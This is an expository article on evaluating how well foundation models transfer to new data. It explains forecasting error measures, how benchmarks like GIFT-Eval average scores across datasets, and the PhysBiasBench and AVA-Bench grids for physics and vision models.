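# Testing what foundation models can transfer: evaluation beyond the averaged error

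## What an averaged error measures and what it leaves out

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once, on a large and varied dataset, so that it can be reused for many tasks. The large language models behind chat assistants are the best-known examples. Developers have since built similar models for photographs, medical scans, satellite images, physical simulations and time series (measurements at regular intervals, such as hourly electricity demand or daily sales).

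The case for a foundation model rests on transfer, the ability to apply what it learned to data and tasks that its training did not cover. Zhao and Ting (2026), in *Foundation Models for Astrophysics*, treat this as the defining property. In their view, a big network with the usual architecture and a huge training set is not a foundation model until someone has shown that what it learned is useful elsewhere. They find that many models in astronomy have the architecture, but comparatively few come with a clear demonstration of transfer.

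Evaluators usually report transfer as a single number, the average of a model's errors on many datasets. This number describes performance across the whole collection, so it depends on how many datasets of each kind the evaluator happened to include. A user often wants to know how well the model forecasts one kind of data at one forecast length, and the average can be a poor guide to that.

### Pretraining and the ways to use a pretrained model

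Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The model typically learns by predicting parts of the data that the developers have hidden, so the data doesn't need to be labelled by hand. Afterwards a user can apply the model zero-shot, meaning without changing its parameters or using labelled examples from the new dataset. Few-shot use adds a small, stated number of examples. Fine-tuning continues the training on data from the new task and updates all the parameters, a small added correction, or only a final output layer. Few-shot use and fine-tuning overlap, because a user can fine-tune on a handful of examples.

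An in-domain test uses new examples of the data the model was trained on, and a cross-domain test uses a different kind of data.

| | Forecasting | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Continue millions of recorded series | Predict the next word of books and web pages | Restore hidden patches of photographs |
| Zero-shot use | Forecast a new shop's sales from its past sales | Translate a sentence on a bare instruction | Sort photographs into categories the user names |
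| Few-shot use | Add a few similar series with their outcomes to the input | Add three translated sentences to the prompt | Supply five labelled photographs per category |
| Fine-tuning | Train further on the shop's own records | Train further on a hospital's notes | Train further on labelled X-rays |
| In-domain test | Electricity demand, after training on electricity demand | New press articles, after training on the press | New galaxies from the same sky survey |
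| Cross-domain test | Hospital admissions, after training on electricity demand | Legal contracts, after training on the press | Galaxies from another survey's telescope |

"Zero-shot" means something slightly different in forecasting than elsewhere. A language model that classifies a film review zero-shot sees no classified reviews, whereas a zero-shot forecaster always sees the recent past of the series it has to continue. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) gives the model every observation up to a cutoff date, has it predict the next stretch of values, and repeats this at up to 20 cutoffs. The past values measure the same quantity the model has to predict, so it has plenty of evidence about its target.

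How much past data a model receives depends on the test. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters from several laboratories. It gave Google's TimesFM 512 past steps and VisionTS 2,000, and for Salesforce's Moirai it searched for the best length between 1,000 and 8,000. It also used validation data to help choose a seasonality setting for VisionTS. All of these runs count as zero-shot because nobody changed the models' parameters. VisionTS is also about as cross-domain as a model can get, because its developers took an existing model pretrained on pictures and recast forecasting as reconstructing an image.

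### The error measures

Write $y_1,\dots,y_n$ for the true values and $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_n$ for the predictions. The mean absolute error is

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_i-\hat y_i| .$$

It counts every unit of error the same and rewards a forecast at the median of what might happen. The mean squared error,

$$\text{MSE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2 ,$$

rewards a forecast at the mean and, above all, the avoidance of large misses. Suppose one model misses five values by 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and another misses each of them by 2. Both have an MAE of 2. Their MSEs are 8 and 4.

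Neither measure allows a comparison of megawatts with restaurant visitors, since both depend on the units of the data. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) gets round this by dividing by the error of a very simple forecast, the seasonal naive rule, which copies the value from one season earlier: last January's figure for this January. For a single series with $T$ past values, a horizon of $H$ steps and a season of $m$ steps,

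$$a=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{i=1}^{T-m}|y_{i+m}-y_i| ,\qquad \text{MASE}=\frac{1}{a}\left(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\hat y_{T+h}-y_{T+h}|\right) .$$

A MASE of 0.8 means that the model's average error is 20 per cent smaller than $a$, the copying rule's average error on the series' own history. The measure becomes unreliable when $a$ is close to zero, as it can be for a spare part that rarely sells.

Models of physical systems predict a whole field of values, such as the velocity of a fluid at every point of a grid, and their developers often use the relative L2 error:

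$$\text{relative } L_2=\frac{\lVert \hat y-y\rVert_2}{\lVert y\rVert_2}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i(\hat y_i-y_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2}} .$$

A value of 0.05 means the error is 5 per cent of the size of the true field, and a model that predicts zero everywhere scores exactly 1. The measure mostly reflects accuracy where the field is strong, so a small vortex in a region of weak flow hardly affects it, however much that vortex matters to an engineer.

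The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is for forecasts that come as a range of possibilities. If $F(x)$ is the probability that the forecast gives to values up to $x$, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx ,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The score rewards a distribution that sits close to the outcome and is no wider than it needs to be. For a forecast of one fixed number it reduces to the absolute error.

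The CRPS is also an average of quantile scores. A 0.9 quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. Its quantile score is 2 × 0.9 × 10 = 18 if the outcome lands 10 units above it, and 2 × 0.1 × 10 = 2 if the outcome lands 10 units below it. Aksu and colleagues approximate the CRPS with nine quantiles, from 0.1 to 0.9. Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, needs separate checks because a low CRPS does not establish it.

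These measures already involve some averaging. Aksu and colleagues add up the quantile losses over a dataset and divide by the sum of its absolute values, so series with large values count more than series with small ones. Shchur and colleagues first divide each series' loss by the error of a naive forecast for that series, so all series count about equally.

### How a benchmark gets to one number

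GIFT-Eval, which Aksu and colleagues built at Salesforce AI Research, is a good example of the rest of the process because the paper reports its results at every level. GIFT-Eval sets aside the last tenth of each dataset for testing and defines 97 test settings, each a combination of a dataset, a sampling frequency and a forecast length. For most datasets, the forecast length can be short, medium (ten times the short length) or long (fifteen times).

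Accounts of the benchmark's size differ. The current version of *GIFT-Eval* (2024) lists 23 datasets, 15 with a single variable and eight with several, while an earlier abstract gives 28. Shchur and colleagues count 55, apparently because they count a dataset once for each frequency at which it appears, but they agree on the 97 settings. The current version also gives a total of 177 million data points, but its tables add up to 157,981,412. The tables are probably right, since the workshop version gives 157 million.

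In each setting, the authors divide a model's score by the score of the seasonal naive rule, which copies the last season. A ratio of 1 means the model does no better than this rule, and 0.6 means its error is 40 per cent lower. They average these ratios over the settings. They also rank all the models by CRPS in each setting and average the ranks.

An evaluator can combine a model's errors $e_1,\dots,e_R$ on $R$ datasets in at least three common ways. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the errors divided by $R$. The geometric mean is $(e_1e_2\cdots e_R)^{1/R}$. The mean rank is the average of the model's ranks across the datasets, where the best model on each dataset gets rank 1, the next best gets rank 2 and so on. It ignores how far apart the models' errors are. A small example with two models and four equally weighted domains shows how the three methods differ.

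| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Domain 4 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 1.25 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.75 |

The models tie on the arithmetic mean, and A wins on the other two summaries because it leads in three domains. For someone whose data come from domain 4, B is the better choice regardless of the last three columns, because its error in that domain is half of A's.

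A single extreme error can dominate an arithmetic mean, as the GIFT-Eval results show. On the energy data, AutoETS, an automated version of the classical statistical method of exponential smoothing, has an average CRPS 4.31 × 10²³ times that of the seasonal naive rule, which copies last season. Yet its mean rank there is 15.81, against 15.84 for the naive rule, so the two did about equally well in a typical setting. At least one AutoETS forecast must have reached absurd values and inflated the average.

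Counting how often a model ranks first can hide how badly it does elsewhere. Crossformer, a neural network trained separately for each dataset, took first place in 16 of the 97 settings, more than any other model. But it came last of 21 models in every economics and finance setting, with an average CRPS 127 times the naive rule's.

Shchur and colleagues divide a model's error on each dataset by the baseline's, limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and take the geometric mean. They avoid the arithmetic mean because its verdict can depend on which model serves as the baseline. If a model halves the baseline's error on one dataset and doubles it on another, the arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, and the model looks 25 per cent worse than the baseline. If the two switch roles, the baseline looks 25 per cent worse than the model. The geometric mean is 1 either way. They subtract the geometric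 mean from 1 to get a "skill score" and report it with a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. They warn that the win rate ignores the size of a win and shifts whenever someone adds a model. AutoGluon's *Forecast evaluation leaderboard* pairs a geometric mean of relative errors with a mean rank, and *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) uses both of Shchur and colleagues' measures, so reporting a geometric mean alongside a win rate or rank has become something of a convention.

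Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, think the convention is risky. They drew test data from a standard normal distribution and scored two forecasts, the true distribution and a narrower one with a standard deviation of 0.85. With the 0.9 quantile score and only four test points per series, the true forecast had the better mean score (0.35 against 0.36), but the narrow forecast had the better mean rank (1.41 against 1.59). In about two-thirds of series, all four points fall below the true 0.9 quantile, and the narrow forecast scores better because its quantile is lower. On the remaining series it scores much worse, but ranking ignores the size of the difference. They argue that medians, win rates and geometric means of ratios can mislead in the same way, and they recommend scaling each series' score and taking the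 plain mean.

Their objection to the mean rank holds mostly for short test sets and extreme quantiles. With 28 points per series, the mean rank picked the true forecast on the 0.9 quantile, and on the CRPS it did so with only four points. Huge errors from AutoETS also distorted the plain mean they prefer. The choice between the two depends largely on whether a huge error would really harm the user or is a numerical accident that any sensible safeguard would catch, and no formula can determine that. When the mean and the mean rank disagree, the cause is probably a few datasets with very large errors, and someone should look at them before choosing a model.

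### The mix of datasets decides the winner

All three averages depend on which datasets are included. In the example above, if a share $w$ of the datasets comes from domain 4, model A's arithmetic mean is $0.20+0.40w$. This equals B's 0.30 only when $w=1/4$, so adding one dataset from any domain breaks the tie.

| Test collection | A, arithmetic mean | A, geometric mean | Datasets A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
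| One dataset per domain | 0.30 | 0.26 | 3 of 4 |
| One more from domain 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 4 of 5 |
| One more from domain 4 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 3 of 5 |
| Three more from domain 4 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 3 of 7 |

B scores 0.30 in every row. With both models unchanged, adding one dataset from domain 4 makes B the winner on both means, and adding three makes it the winner on ranks as well.

Real benchmarks also have uneven mixes, and the proportions depend on what one counts. The shares below follow from the tables of Aksu and colleagues, and the numbers of settings are the ones that reproduce their published mean ranks.

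| Domain | Share of series | Share of data points | Settings (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and finance | 69% | 16% | 6 |
| Energy | 1% | 47% | 32 |
| Healthcare | 1% | under 1% | 5 |
| Nature | 23% | 2% | 15 |
| Sales | 3% | under 1% | 4 |
| Transport | 1% | 24% | 15 |
| Web and cloud operations | 2% | 11% | 20 |

An average over series would mostly measure performance on economic data. The average over settings used in the paper gives a third of its weight to energy. Some of that weight comes from reusing one dataset at several frequencies and forecast lengths. Shchur and colleagues avoid repeating horizons in their own benchmark because such tests are correlated and add little new information.

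The mix of domains affected the headline result. Across all 97 settings, the best model was PatchTST, a neural network trained from scratch on each dataset, with an average CRPS of 0.563 relative to the naive rule. Moirai-Large, a foundation model, came second with 0.593. Yet PatchTST had the lowest CRPS in only one of the seven domains, web and cloud operations, where it scored 0.518 and Moirai-Large scored 0.742. Without those 20 settings, Moirai-Large leads by the paper's figures, with about 0.555 against 0.575 for PatchTST. These models are from 2024, and newer ones have appeared since. But a prospective user most needs to know whether a foundation model beats a model trained only on the target data, and here the answer depended on one domain.

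*Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) compared 38 methods of forecasting demand for products that sell irregularly. The method with the lowest mean absolute scaled error (MASE) on one company's order book did not consistently lead across types of demand. More accurate methods also tended to result in fewer completely filled orders. Reporting a separate error for each type of demand would have shown the differences between types but not the effect on orders, because no error measure in the study was a proxy for the service customers received.

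### Disaggregated evaluation

The usual remedy is to report results separately for each group of cases, beside the average or instead of it. The term for this, disaggregated evaluation, comes from research on fairness. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. The idea predates the paper, which cites earlier work on model cards, short documents that describe how a model performs and for whom. It also cites the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

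If a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system that gets every A case right and every B case wrong has an accuracy of 90 per cent.

The practice of reporting results separately for different groups of people spread easily to different test conditions. Barocas and colleagues note that face recognition researchers were already reporting results by pose and lighting in the early 2000s. They also describe a study that tested six image classifiers on photographs of household objects from fifty countries. All six did markedly worse on pictures from lower-income countries and households, which is both a fairness problem and a transfer problem.

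Forecasting benchmarks now also break down results by domain, horizon and sampling frequency. *It's TIME*, which introduces a benchmark of 50 fresh datasets, also groups results by measured properties of the series. A dataset's domain label is a rough guide to its behaviour, since two energy series can be less alike than an energy series and a traffic series with the same daily pattern.

Splitting the results leaves fewer tests in each group. On GIFT-Eval's sales data, the best CRPS was 0.364 and the second best was 0.365, and a gap that small across only four settings is not a sound basis for choosing a model. Barocas and colleagues similarly note that an evaluation reporting results for groups of people needs enough data on each group, which gets harder as the number of groups grows.

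Reporting errors for one factor at a time can still hide a failure that appears only when two factors combine. *Gender Shades*, which Barocas and colleagues discuss, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rates were higher for women with darker skin than for women overall or for people with darker skin overall. Lighting can also interact with skin tone. Poor light harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so an evaluator who tests only in good light will miss the disparity.

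## Laying out the conditions as a grid

To catch a failure that appears only when two factors combine, an evaluator has to choose the combinations before running the tests. The evaluator first writes down the claim about transfer and lists what could make it false, then varies each of those factors separately while holding the others fixed.

The claim that pretraining helps a model forecast physical systems may be true for reacting chemicals but false for waves, or true for the next time step but false ten steps later. The model's accuracy may also come from its size or network design rather than pretraining. Comparing a large pretrained model with a small one trained from scratch can't settle this, because the models differ in both size and pretraining. The right comparison is with a model of the same design and size, trained from scratch on only the target data.

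A grid contains every combination of the factors' settings, and each cell holds one model's result under one combination. Grids grow quickly. For example, three factors with four settings each make 64 combinations.

### A grid for physical systems

In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a grid of this kind for foundation models that forecast physical fields, and released the data as *PhysBiasBench*. Each system follows a partial differential equation, a rule for how a quantity such as velocity changes over time at every point in space. A simulator solves the equation on a 64 × 64 spatial grid and saves the field at regular intervals as a series of frames. A model receives five frames and forecasts the next fifteen.

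| Factor | Settings | What could make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | 8 | The model is good at only some kinds of physics |
| Training mixture | 3 | The result depends on which examples dominate the training data |
| Time between frames | 5 | The model works only at the speeds it was trained on |
| Complexity of the starting field | 5 | The model works only on starting fields like those in training |
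| Architecture (network design) | 5 | The result holds for one design only |
| Variant | 4 | Any gain comes from size, or pretraining does harm |
| Horizon | 5 | Small early errors grow into large ones |

Multiplying the settings gives 8 × 3 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 60,000 measurements.

Of the eight equations, Fisher–KPP describes a spreading population, Gray–Scott describes two reacting chemicals, and Swift–Hohenberg describes pattern formation. Burgers, Kolmogorov flow and Decay are fluid-like, Kuramoto–Sivashinsky is chaotic, and the last is the ordinary wave equation. The five architectures are DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon. Each comes in four variants, one trained from scratch and three (small, medium and large) pretrained and then fine-tuned on the benchmark's data. The scratch variant is the same size as the medium one.

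The simulator saves 100 frames per run. Taking every frame gives the slowest film, and taking every fifth gives the fastest. Models train on every second, third or fourth frame, so the slowest and fastest films appear only in the tests. Starting fields have five levels of complexity, and training covers the middle three. Training always pairs the slowest of its three speeds with the simplest of its three levels, the middle speed with the middle level, and the fastest speed with the most complex level. The tests cover all 25 combinations of speed and complexity, called regimes.

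| Frames used | Very simple start | Simple | Medium | Complex | Very complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every one | both new | new speed | new speed | new speed | both new |
| Every 2nd | new start | familiar | new pairing | new pairing | new start |
| Every 3rd | new start | new pairing | familiar | new pairing | new start |
| Every 4th | new start | new pairing | new pairing | familiar | new start |
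| Every 5th | both new | new speed | new speed | new speed | both new |

A test on the three familiar regimes alone could not separate the effect of speed from that of complexity, because the two rise together.

All three training mixtures contain 300 simulated runs for each equation, according to the dataset card of *PhysBiasBench*. The simple mixture has 200 runs from the simple regime and 50 from each of the other two, the balanced mixture has 100 from each, and the complex mixture has 200 from the complex regime. Because the total is the same, differences in results between mixtures can't be due to one having more data.

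Changing some factors still changes others. For seven of the equations, the number of blobs or the fineness of the waves sets the complexity of the starting field. For Kolmogorov flow, the evaluators instead changed the force that drives the fluid, so this factor alters the equation as well as the starting state. Wider spacing between frames also makes the test cover more of the run, since 20 frames span 19 simulator intervals in the slowest film and 95 in the fastest.

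The 60,000 measurements are not fully independent. The five horizons are different averages over the same fifteen forecast frames, and all five speeds reuse the same 50 test runs for each kind of starting field. The grid also leaves out some factors that an engineer would care about. Each equation keeps the same coefficients, so the benchmark can't test whether a model fine-tuned on a thin fluid can handle a thicker one.

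### Five measures of where a model is weak

Chu and colleagues compute the relative L2 error for every forecast frame of every test run and then average, so a run with a strong field counts no more than a run with a weak one. $E(m,p,c)$ is the resulting error of model $m$ on equation $p$ in test regime $c$, over the first ten forecast frames unless stated otherwise. They then use this error to define five ratios.

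PDEBias compares a model's error on one equation with its own average over all eight:

$$\text{PDEBias}(m,p)=\frac{E(m,p)}{\frac18\sum_{p'}E(m,p')} .$$

Here $E(m,p)$ is the average over the three familiar regimes. A value of 2 means the model's error on this equation is twice its usual error.

ShiftDamage compares the error in one regime with the same model's error in the set $T$ of familiar regimes, for the same equation:

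$$\text{ShiftDamage}(m,p,c)=\frac{E(m,p,c)}{\frac13\sum_{c'\in T}E(m,p,c')} .$$

RolloutAmplification measures how errors grow when a model forecasts frame after frame:

$$\text{RolloutAmplification}(m,p)=\frac{E_{\text{roll}}(m,p)}{E_{\text{first frame}}(m,p)} .$$

In most of the analysis, $E_{\text{roll}}$ is the average error over the first ten frames. For the comparison of architectures, it is the average over the last five, which lie beyond the range used in training.

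The remaining two measures are percentage reductions in error, so a positive value is an improvement. PretrainingGain compares the scratch variant with the pretrained variant of the same medium size, and ModelSizeGain compares a medium or large pretrained variant, $s$, with the small one:

$$\text{PretrainingGain}=100\times\frac{E_{\text{scratch}}-E_{\text{pretrained, medium}}}{E_{\text{scratch}}},\qquad
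\text{ModelSizeGain}(s)=100\times\frac{E_{\text{small}}-E_{s}}{E_{\text{small}}} .$$

PDEBias, ShiftDamage and RolloutAmplification all compare a model's errors with each other. They are useful because they separate the pattern of the errors from their overall size, but this also means they don't measure how accurate the model is. A model that always predicts zero always has a relative error of 1, so it would score 1 on all three ratios, the value that indicates an even, robust and stable model.

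### Differences between equations and horizons

Accuracy varied greatly between equations, even in the familiar regimes with the balanced training mixture. On Fisher–KPP, the median error of the 20 models (five architectures in four variants each) was 0.011. The worst result was an error of 1.33, from the medium-sized MORPH on the wave equation, which is worse than forecasting zero everywhere.

PDEBias shows that architectures have different weaknesses. DPOT and GPhyT do poorly mainly on Kolmogorov flow, and MORPH and MPP mainly on waves. The four variants of an architecture tend to share its weaknesses, so neither pretraining nor size removes them.

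PDEBias is easy to misread, though, because a model with a higher value can still have the lower error. On Kolmogorov flow, the medium DPOT has a PDEBias of 3.33 and the medium MORPH has 1.51. Multiplying each model's first-frame error by its growth gives actual errors of about 0.20 for DPOT and 0.81 for MORPH, so DPOT is the better choice for forecasting Kolmogorov flow. Its ratio is high only because it does so well on the other equations.

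Across the 160 pairs of a model and an equation, the first-frame error had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the average error over ten frames, but only 0.04 with the growth in error. The ten-frame average is the first-frame error multiplied by the growth, and the first-frame error varied more. It ranged from 0.002 to 0.37, a factor of about 185, while growth ranged from 0.9 to 31.5, a factor of 35. The first-frame error therefore mostly determines which models end up with large errors, but a one-step test doesn't show which models deteriorate quickly.

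On the wave equation, the ranking of two models changed with the length of the prediction. The medium MORPH had a first-frame error of 0.060 and the medium Poseidon 0.100, so a one-step test would favour MORPH. By the fifteenth frame, MORPH's error had grown to 4.56 and Poseidon's to 0.59.

Slow error growth isn't enough for an accurate long forecast either. Poseidon's errors grew the least over ten frames, by an average factor of 2.09, but it also had the highest average first-frame error, 0.072. DPOT's errors grew by a factor of 4.34, but from an average of only 0.019. Among the large variants on the wave equation, DPOT still had the smaller error at frame fifteen, 0.10 against Poseidon's 0.61.

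Changing the speed of the film generally raised the error more than changing the starting field. With the balanced mixture, the average error rose from 0.225 in the familiar regimes to 0.428 at new speeds, but only to 0.287 with new starting fields. It also rose, to 0.282, for new pairings of a familiar speed with a familiar level of complexity, even though these pairings lie between the training regimes.

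For the wave equation, mean ShiftDamage was around 9 at both new speeds. The slower speed should be easier to predict, since each frame differs less from the one before it. The high error there suggests that the models had learned how far a wave moves in a typical training step, and did not reliably work out the speed from the five frames they received. Chu and colleagues do not establish what the models learned internally. They propose testing next whether models can recognise a system from its first few frames.

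### Pretraining and model size

Pretraining made the results worse, an effect called negative transfer, in 15 of the 40 pairs of an architecture and an equation (37.5 per cent). These cases were unevenly spread across the architectures, with MPP getting worse on six of the eight equations.

Chu and colleagues also give a mean PretrainingGain of −2.3 per cent, but it is more accurate to say that pretraining usually helped a little and sometimes did great harm. A model can reduce its error by at most 100 per cent but can increase it without limit, so one very bad result can pull the mean below zero. The most extreme value is −199 per cent, for Poseidon on Fisher–KPP, where pretraining roughly tripled the error. Without this pair, the mean of the other 39 is about +2.7 per cent. The median of all 40 can't be negative, because only 15 of the values are.

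A test in only the familiar regimes would also have missed Poseidon's failure on Fisher–KPP. In those regimes, the pretrained model had a slightly lower first-frame error than the scratch model, 0.012 against 0.015, and its error grew no faster. PretrainingGain averages over all 25 regimes, so the failure must have come from those outside the training data. The same pretraining reduced Poseidon's error on Decay by 38 per cent.

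*When Known Physics Helps Neural PDE Models* (2026) found negative transfer between families of equations. On a held-out equation, a model pretrained on related equations had an error of 0.186, while a model trained from scratch had an error of 0.094, and the confidence intervals were clearly separated. The pretraining data covered only four families of equations and the amount of target data was modest, so the result may not carry over to models with much broader pretraining.

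Larger models did better more often than not. The large model had the lowest error of the three pretrained sizes in 23 of the 40 pairs, but error fell at each step from small to medium to large in only 18. In 20 of the 80 comparisons between a medium or large model and its small counterpart, the small model had the lower error. Nine of these 20 cases involved MORPH. In one, on the wave equation, the medium model's error was 50 per cent higher than the small model's, although the large model's was about a third lower. In six of the 20 cases the difference was 3 per cent or less, which is too small to mean much without an estimate of its uncertainty.

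The architectures therefore fail in different ways, and a fix for one may not help another. MORPH has the most trouble with long forecasts, where its error over the last five frames was on average 22.8 times its first-frame error. MPP gains least reliably from pretraining. Poseidon and GPhyT have more even profiles, though Poseidon's larger variants did far worse than the small one on Fisher–KPP. DPOT has the highest average ShiftDamage outside the familiar regimes, 8.66. Chu and colleagues conclude that DPOT is the most sensitive to new conditions, but this conclusion depends on a ratio with a very small denominator.

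### When a ratio rises while the error falls

The problem is clearest when the training mixture changes. Moving from the simple to the complex mixture lowered the average error at new speeds but raised mean ShiftDamage.

| | Simple mixture | Complex mixture | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, familiar regimes | 0.240 | 0.224 | −7% |
| Average error, new speeds | 0.436 | 0.424 | −3% |
| Second row divided by first | 1.82 | 1.89 | +4% |
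| Mean ShiftDamage, new speeds | 4.33 | 4.98 | +15% |

A user who picked a mixture by ShiftDamage would choose the simple one and get larger average errors in both kinds of regime. The ratio rose because its denominator, the error in the familiar regimes, fell by more than the error at new speeds. The absolute gap between the two errors rose only from 0.196 to 0.200. Chu and colleagues recognise this and describe the change as an uneven transfer of gains, not a loss of accuracy.

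In the table, the simple mixture's average error at new speeds is 1.8 times its average error in the familiar regimes, but its mean ShiftDamage is 4.33. The two figures come from the same forecasts and differ because, for ShiftDamage, the evaluators divide separately for each model and equation and then average the ratios. Two made-up equations are enough to reproduce a gap like this.

| | Familiar error | Error after the shift | Ratio |
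|---|---|---|---|
| Easy equation | 0.01 | 0.07 | 7.0 |
| Hard equation | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0.205 | 0.335 | 4.25 |

Dividing the averages gives 0.335 / 0.205, or about 1.6, while the mean of the ratios is 4.25. In general, let $e_i$ be the familiar error for pair $i$ of a model and an equation, and let $r_i$ be its ratio, so that its error after the shift is $r_ie_i$. Dividing the averages then gives

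$$\frac{\sum_i r_i e_i}{\sum_i e_i}=\sum_i w_i r_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e_i}{\sum_j e_j} .$$

This is also an average of the ratios, but it weights each one by the size of the familiar error, whereas mean ShiftDamage weights them all equally. Fisher–KPP accounts for under 1 per cent of the medium DPOT's total error in the familiar regimes, yet it makes up one-eighth of that model's mean ShiftDamage. An increase of 0.07 produces a ratio of 8 when the familiar error is around 0.01, but only 1.2 when it is 0.40.

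Very small denominators probably also explain why mean ShiftDamage rose by 15 per cent while the ratio of the averages rose by only 4 per cent. In the familiar regimes, the largest relative improvements must have been in pairs whose errors were already small. Such improvements barely change the average error but sharply raise the ratios for those pairs.

The median ratio is much less sensitive to such cases. For the balanced mixture, it is fairly close to the ratio of the averages, while the mean ratio is far from both.

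| Shift, balanced mixture | Average error | Divided by familiar error (0.225) | Median ShiftDamage | Mean ShiftDamage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New speed | 0.428 | 1.90 | 1.9 | 4.75 |
| New starting field | 0.287 | 1.28 | 1.3 | 2.55 |
| Both new | 0.419 | 1.86 | 1.6 | 4.75 |

A new speed typically doubled the error, roughly, but in a minority of cases it multiplied the error many times over, which raised the mean factor to nearly five.

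The same arithmetic makes comparisons between models less reliable. Across the regimes with a new speed, mean ShiftDamage was 3.24 for the scratch variants, 4.22 for the small pretrained ones and 6.28 for the large ones. In many cases, the large variants also had the lowest errors in the familiar regimes, so a given error after the shift produces a higher ratio for them. The means therefore don't show by themselves that pretraining and size make models fragile. Similarly, DPOT scored 8.66 but had the lowest average first-frame error of the five architectures, so its high ratio doesn't establish that it forecasts new conditions worse than the others do.

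The ratio can still be useful. An engineer who can tolerate an error of 5 per cent could use a model with an error of 1 per cent but would have to abandon it if the error rose to 8 per cent, even though 8 per cent would be very good on a harder equation. A high ratio also indicates that a model's accuracy depends closely on the training conditions, which the average error over eight equations would hide.

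Evaluators should report absolute errors, the median ratio and the mean ratio together, because each measures something different. The absolute errors show whether the model is usable before and after the shift. The median ratio describes the typical loss, and a mean far above the median is a reason to look for a few cells with tiny denominators. The geometric mean of the ratios, which Shchur and colleagues use for forecasting models, dampens extreme values but doesn't remove the problem. In the example with two equations it is 3.2, still twice the ratio of the averages.

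### Separating the abilities of vision models

For image models, the factors an evaluator needs to separate are often abilities. To answer a question about how many yellow dogs stand to the left of a stop sign, a model must count, recognise colours, find objects and judge their relative position. An evaluator can't tell from a wrong answer which of these abilities failed.

*AVA-Bench* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) divides visual perception into 14 abilities and tests each separately, using more than 200,000 image-question pairs. To test relative position without also testing whether a model can find the objects, it draws a blue box around one object and a red box around another, then asks where the red one is relative to the blue one. To test depth, it marks an object and asks how far away it is.

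They also match the training and test data, so that the object classes and ranges of answers in the test data appear in the training data. If a model fails to count seven apples, the cause shouldn't be a lack of sevens in the training data. An image model only produces a numerical description of a picture, so they connect it to a small language model that turns the description into an answer. They fine-tune the connection and the language model separately for each ability and leave the image model unchanged.

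The evaluators in the physics benchmark did the opposite and deliberately made the test data differ from the training data. Testing on data that matches the training data shows what information an image model extracts from a picture, while testing on shifted data shows whether that information remains useful under new conditions. An evaluation of transfer needs both tests, because a model that fails after a shift may have lacked the ability in the first place.

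The nine models in the study had very different profiles.

| Model | Reading text (similarity, %) | Orientation (accuracy, %) | Colour (error, lower is better) | Relative position (accuracy, %) | Average rank of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-2 | 81.2 | 79.2 | 12.3 | 99.5 | 2.4 |
| DINOv2 | 10.0 | 85.5 | 21.5 | 99.5 | 5.3 |
| SAM | 9.8 | 69.4 | 9.9 | 90.2 | 7.8 |
| MiDaS | 7.7 | 67.4 | 13.3 | 53.6 | 8.0 |

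SigLIP-2, which learned from images with captions, has the best average rank. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, is the best of the nine models at orientation but nearly useless for reading text. SAM, a model for outlining objects, ranks second to last on average but first on colour. Someone who wanted to sort products by colour would therefore choose the wrong model if they went by average rank.

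On relative position, the ranks from 1 to 7 mean little, since the seven best models all score between 99.0 and 99.7 per cent.

Isolating an ability with coloured boxes worked for most models but not all. Mai and colleagues write that every model handles relative position perfectly when given the boxes, and that without them the models rank according to how well they locate objects. But in their table, MiDaS scores only 53.6 per cent with the boxes, on a question with four possible answers. Either its description of the image loses the boxes or it lacks the ability, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

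The connection to the language model can also cause failures. When Mai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify species and aircraft types from DINOv2's output, its accuracy was 66.3 per cent before the connection and 25.7 per cent after it. So a low score on one ability doesn't prove that the image model lacks it, because the information may have been lost before the language model answered.

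The score for a single ability can also average over different conditions. When an object filled 30 to 50 per cent of the picture, the models located it about equally well. The gaps between them widened as objects got smaller, and SAM and MiDaS scored poorly overall mostly because of small objects. Their low rank for locating objects would matter little to someone who photographs one large item at a time.

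### Choosing a smaller grid

Few evaluators have the resources for tens of thousands of measurements, but only some factors in a grid require training new models. The others only require running existing ones. The loading program of *PhysBiasBench* prepares one equation and one training mixture at a time. If each combination of architecture, variant, equation and mixture needed its own training run, the full grid required 5 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 480 runs. The 25 test regimes then needed only more forecasts, and the five horizons needed only different averages. An evaluator with a small budget should therefore cut the factors that involve training and keep a wide range of test conditions.

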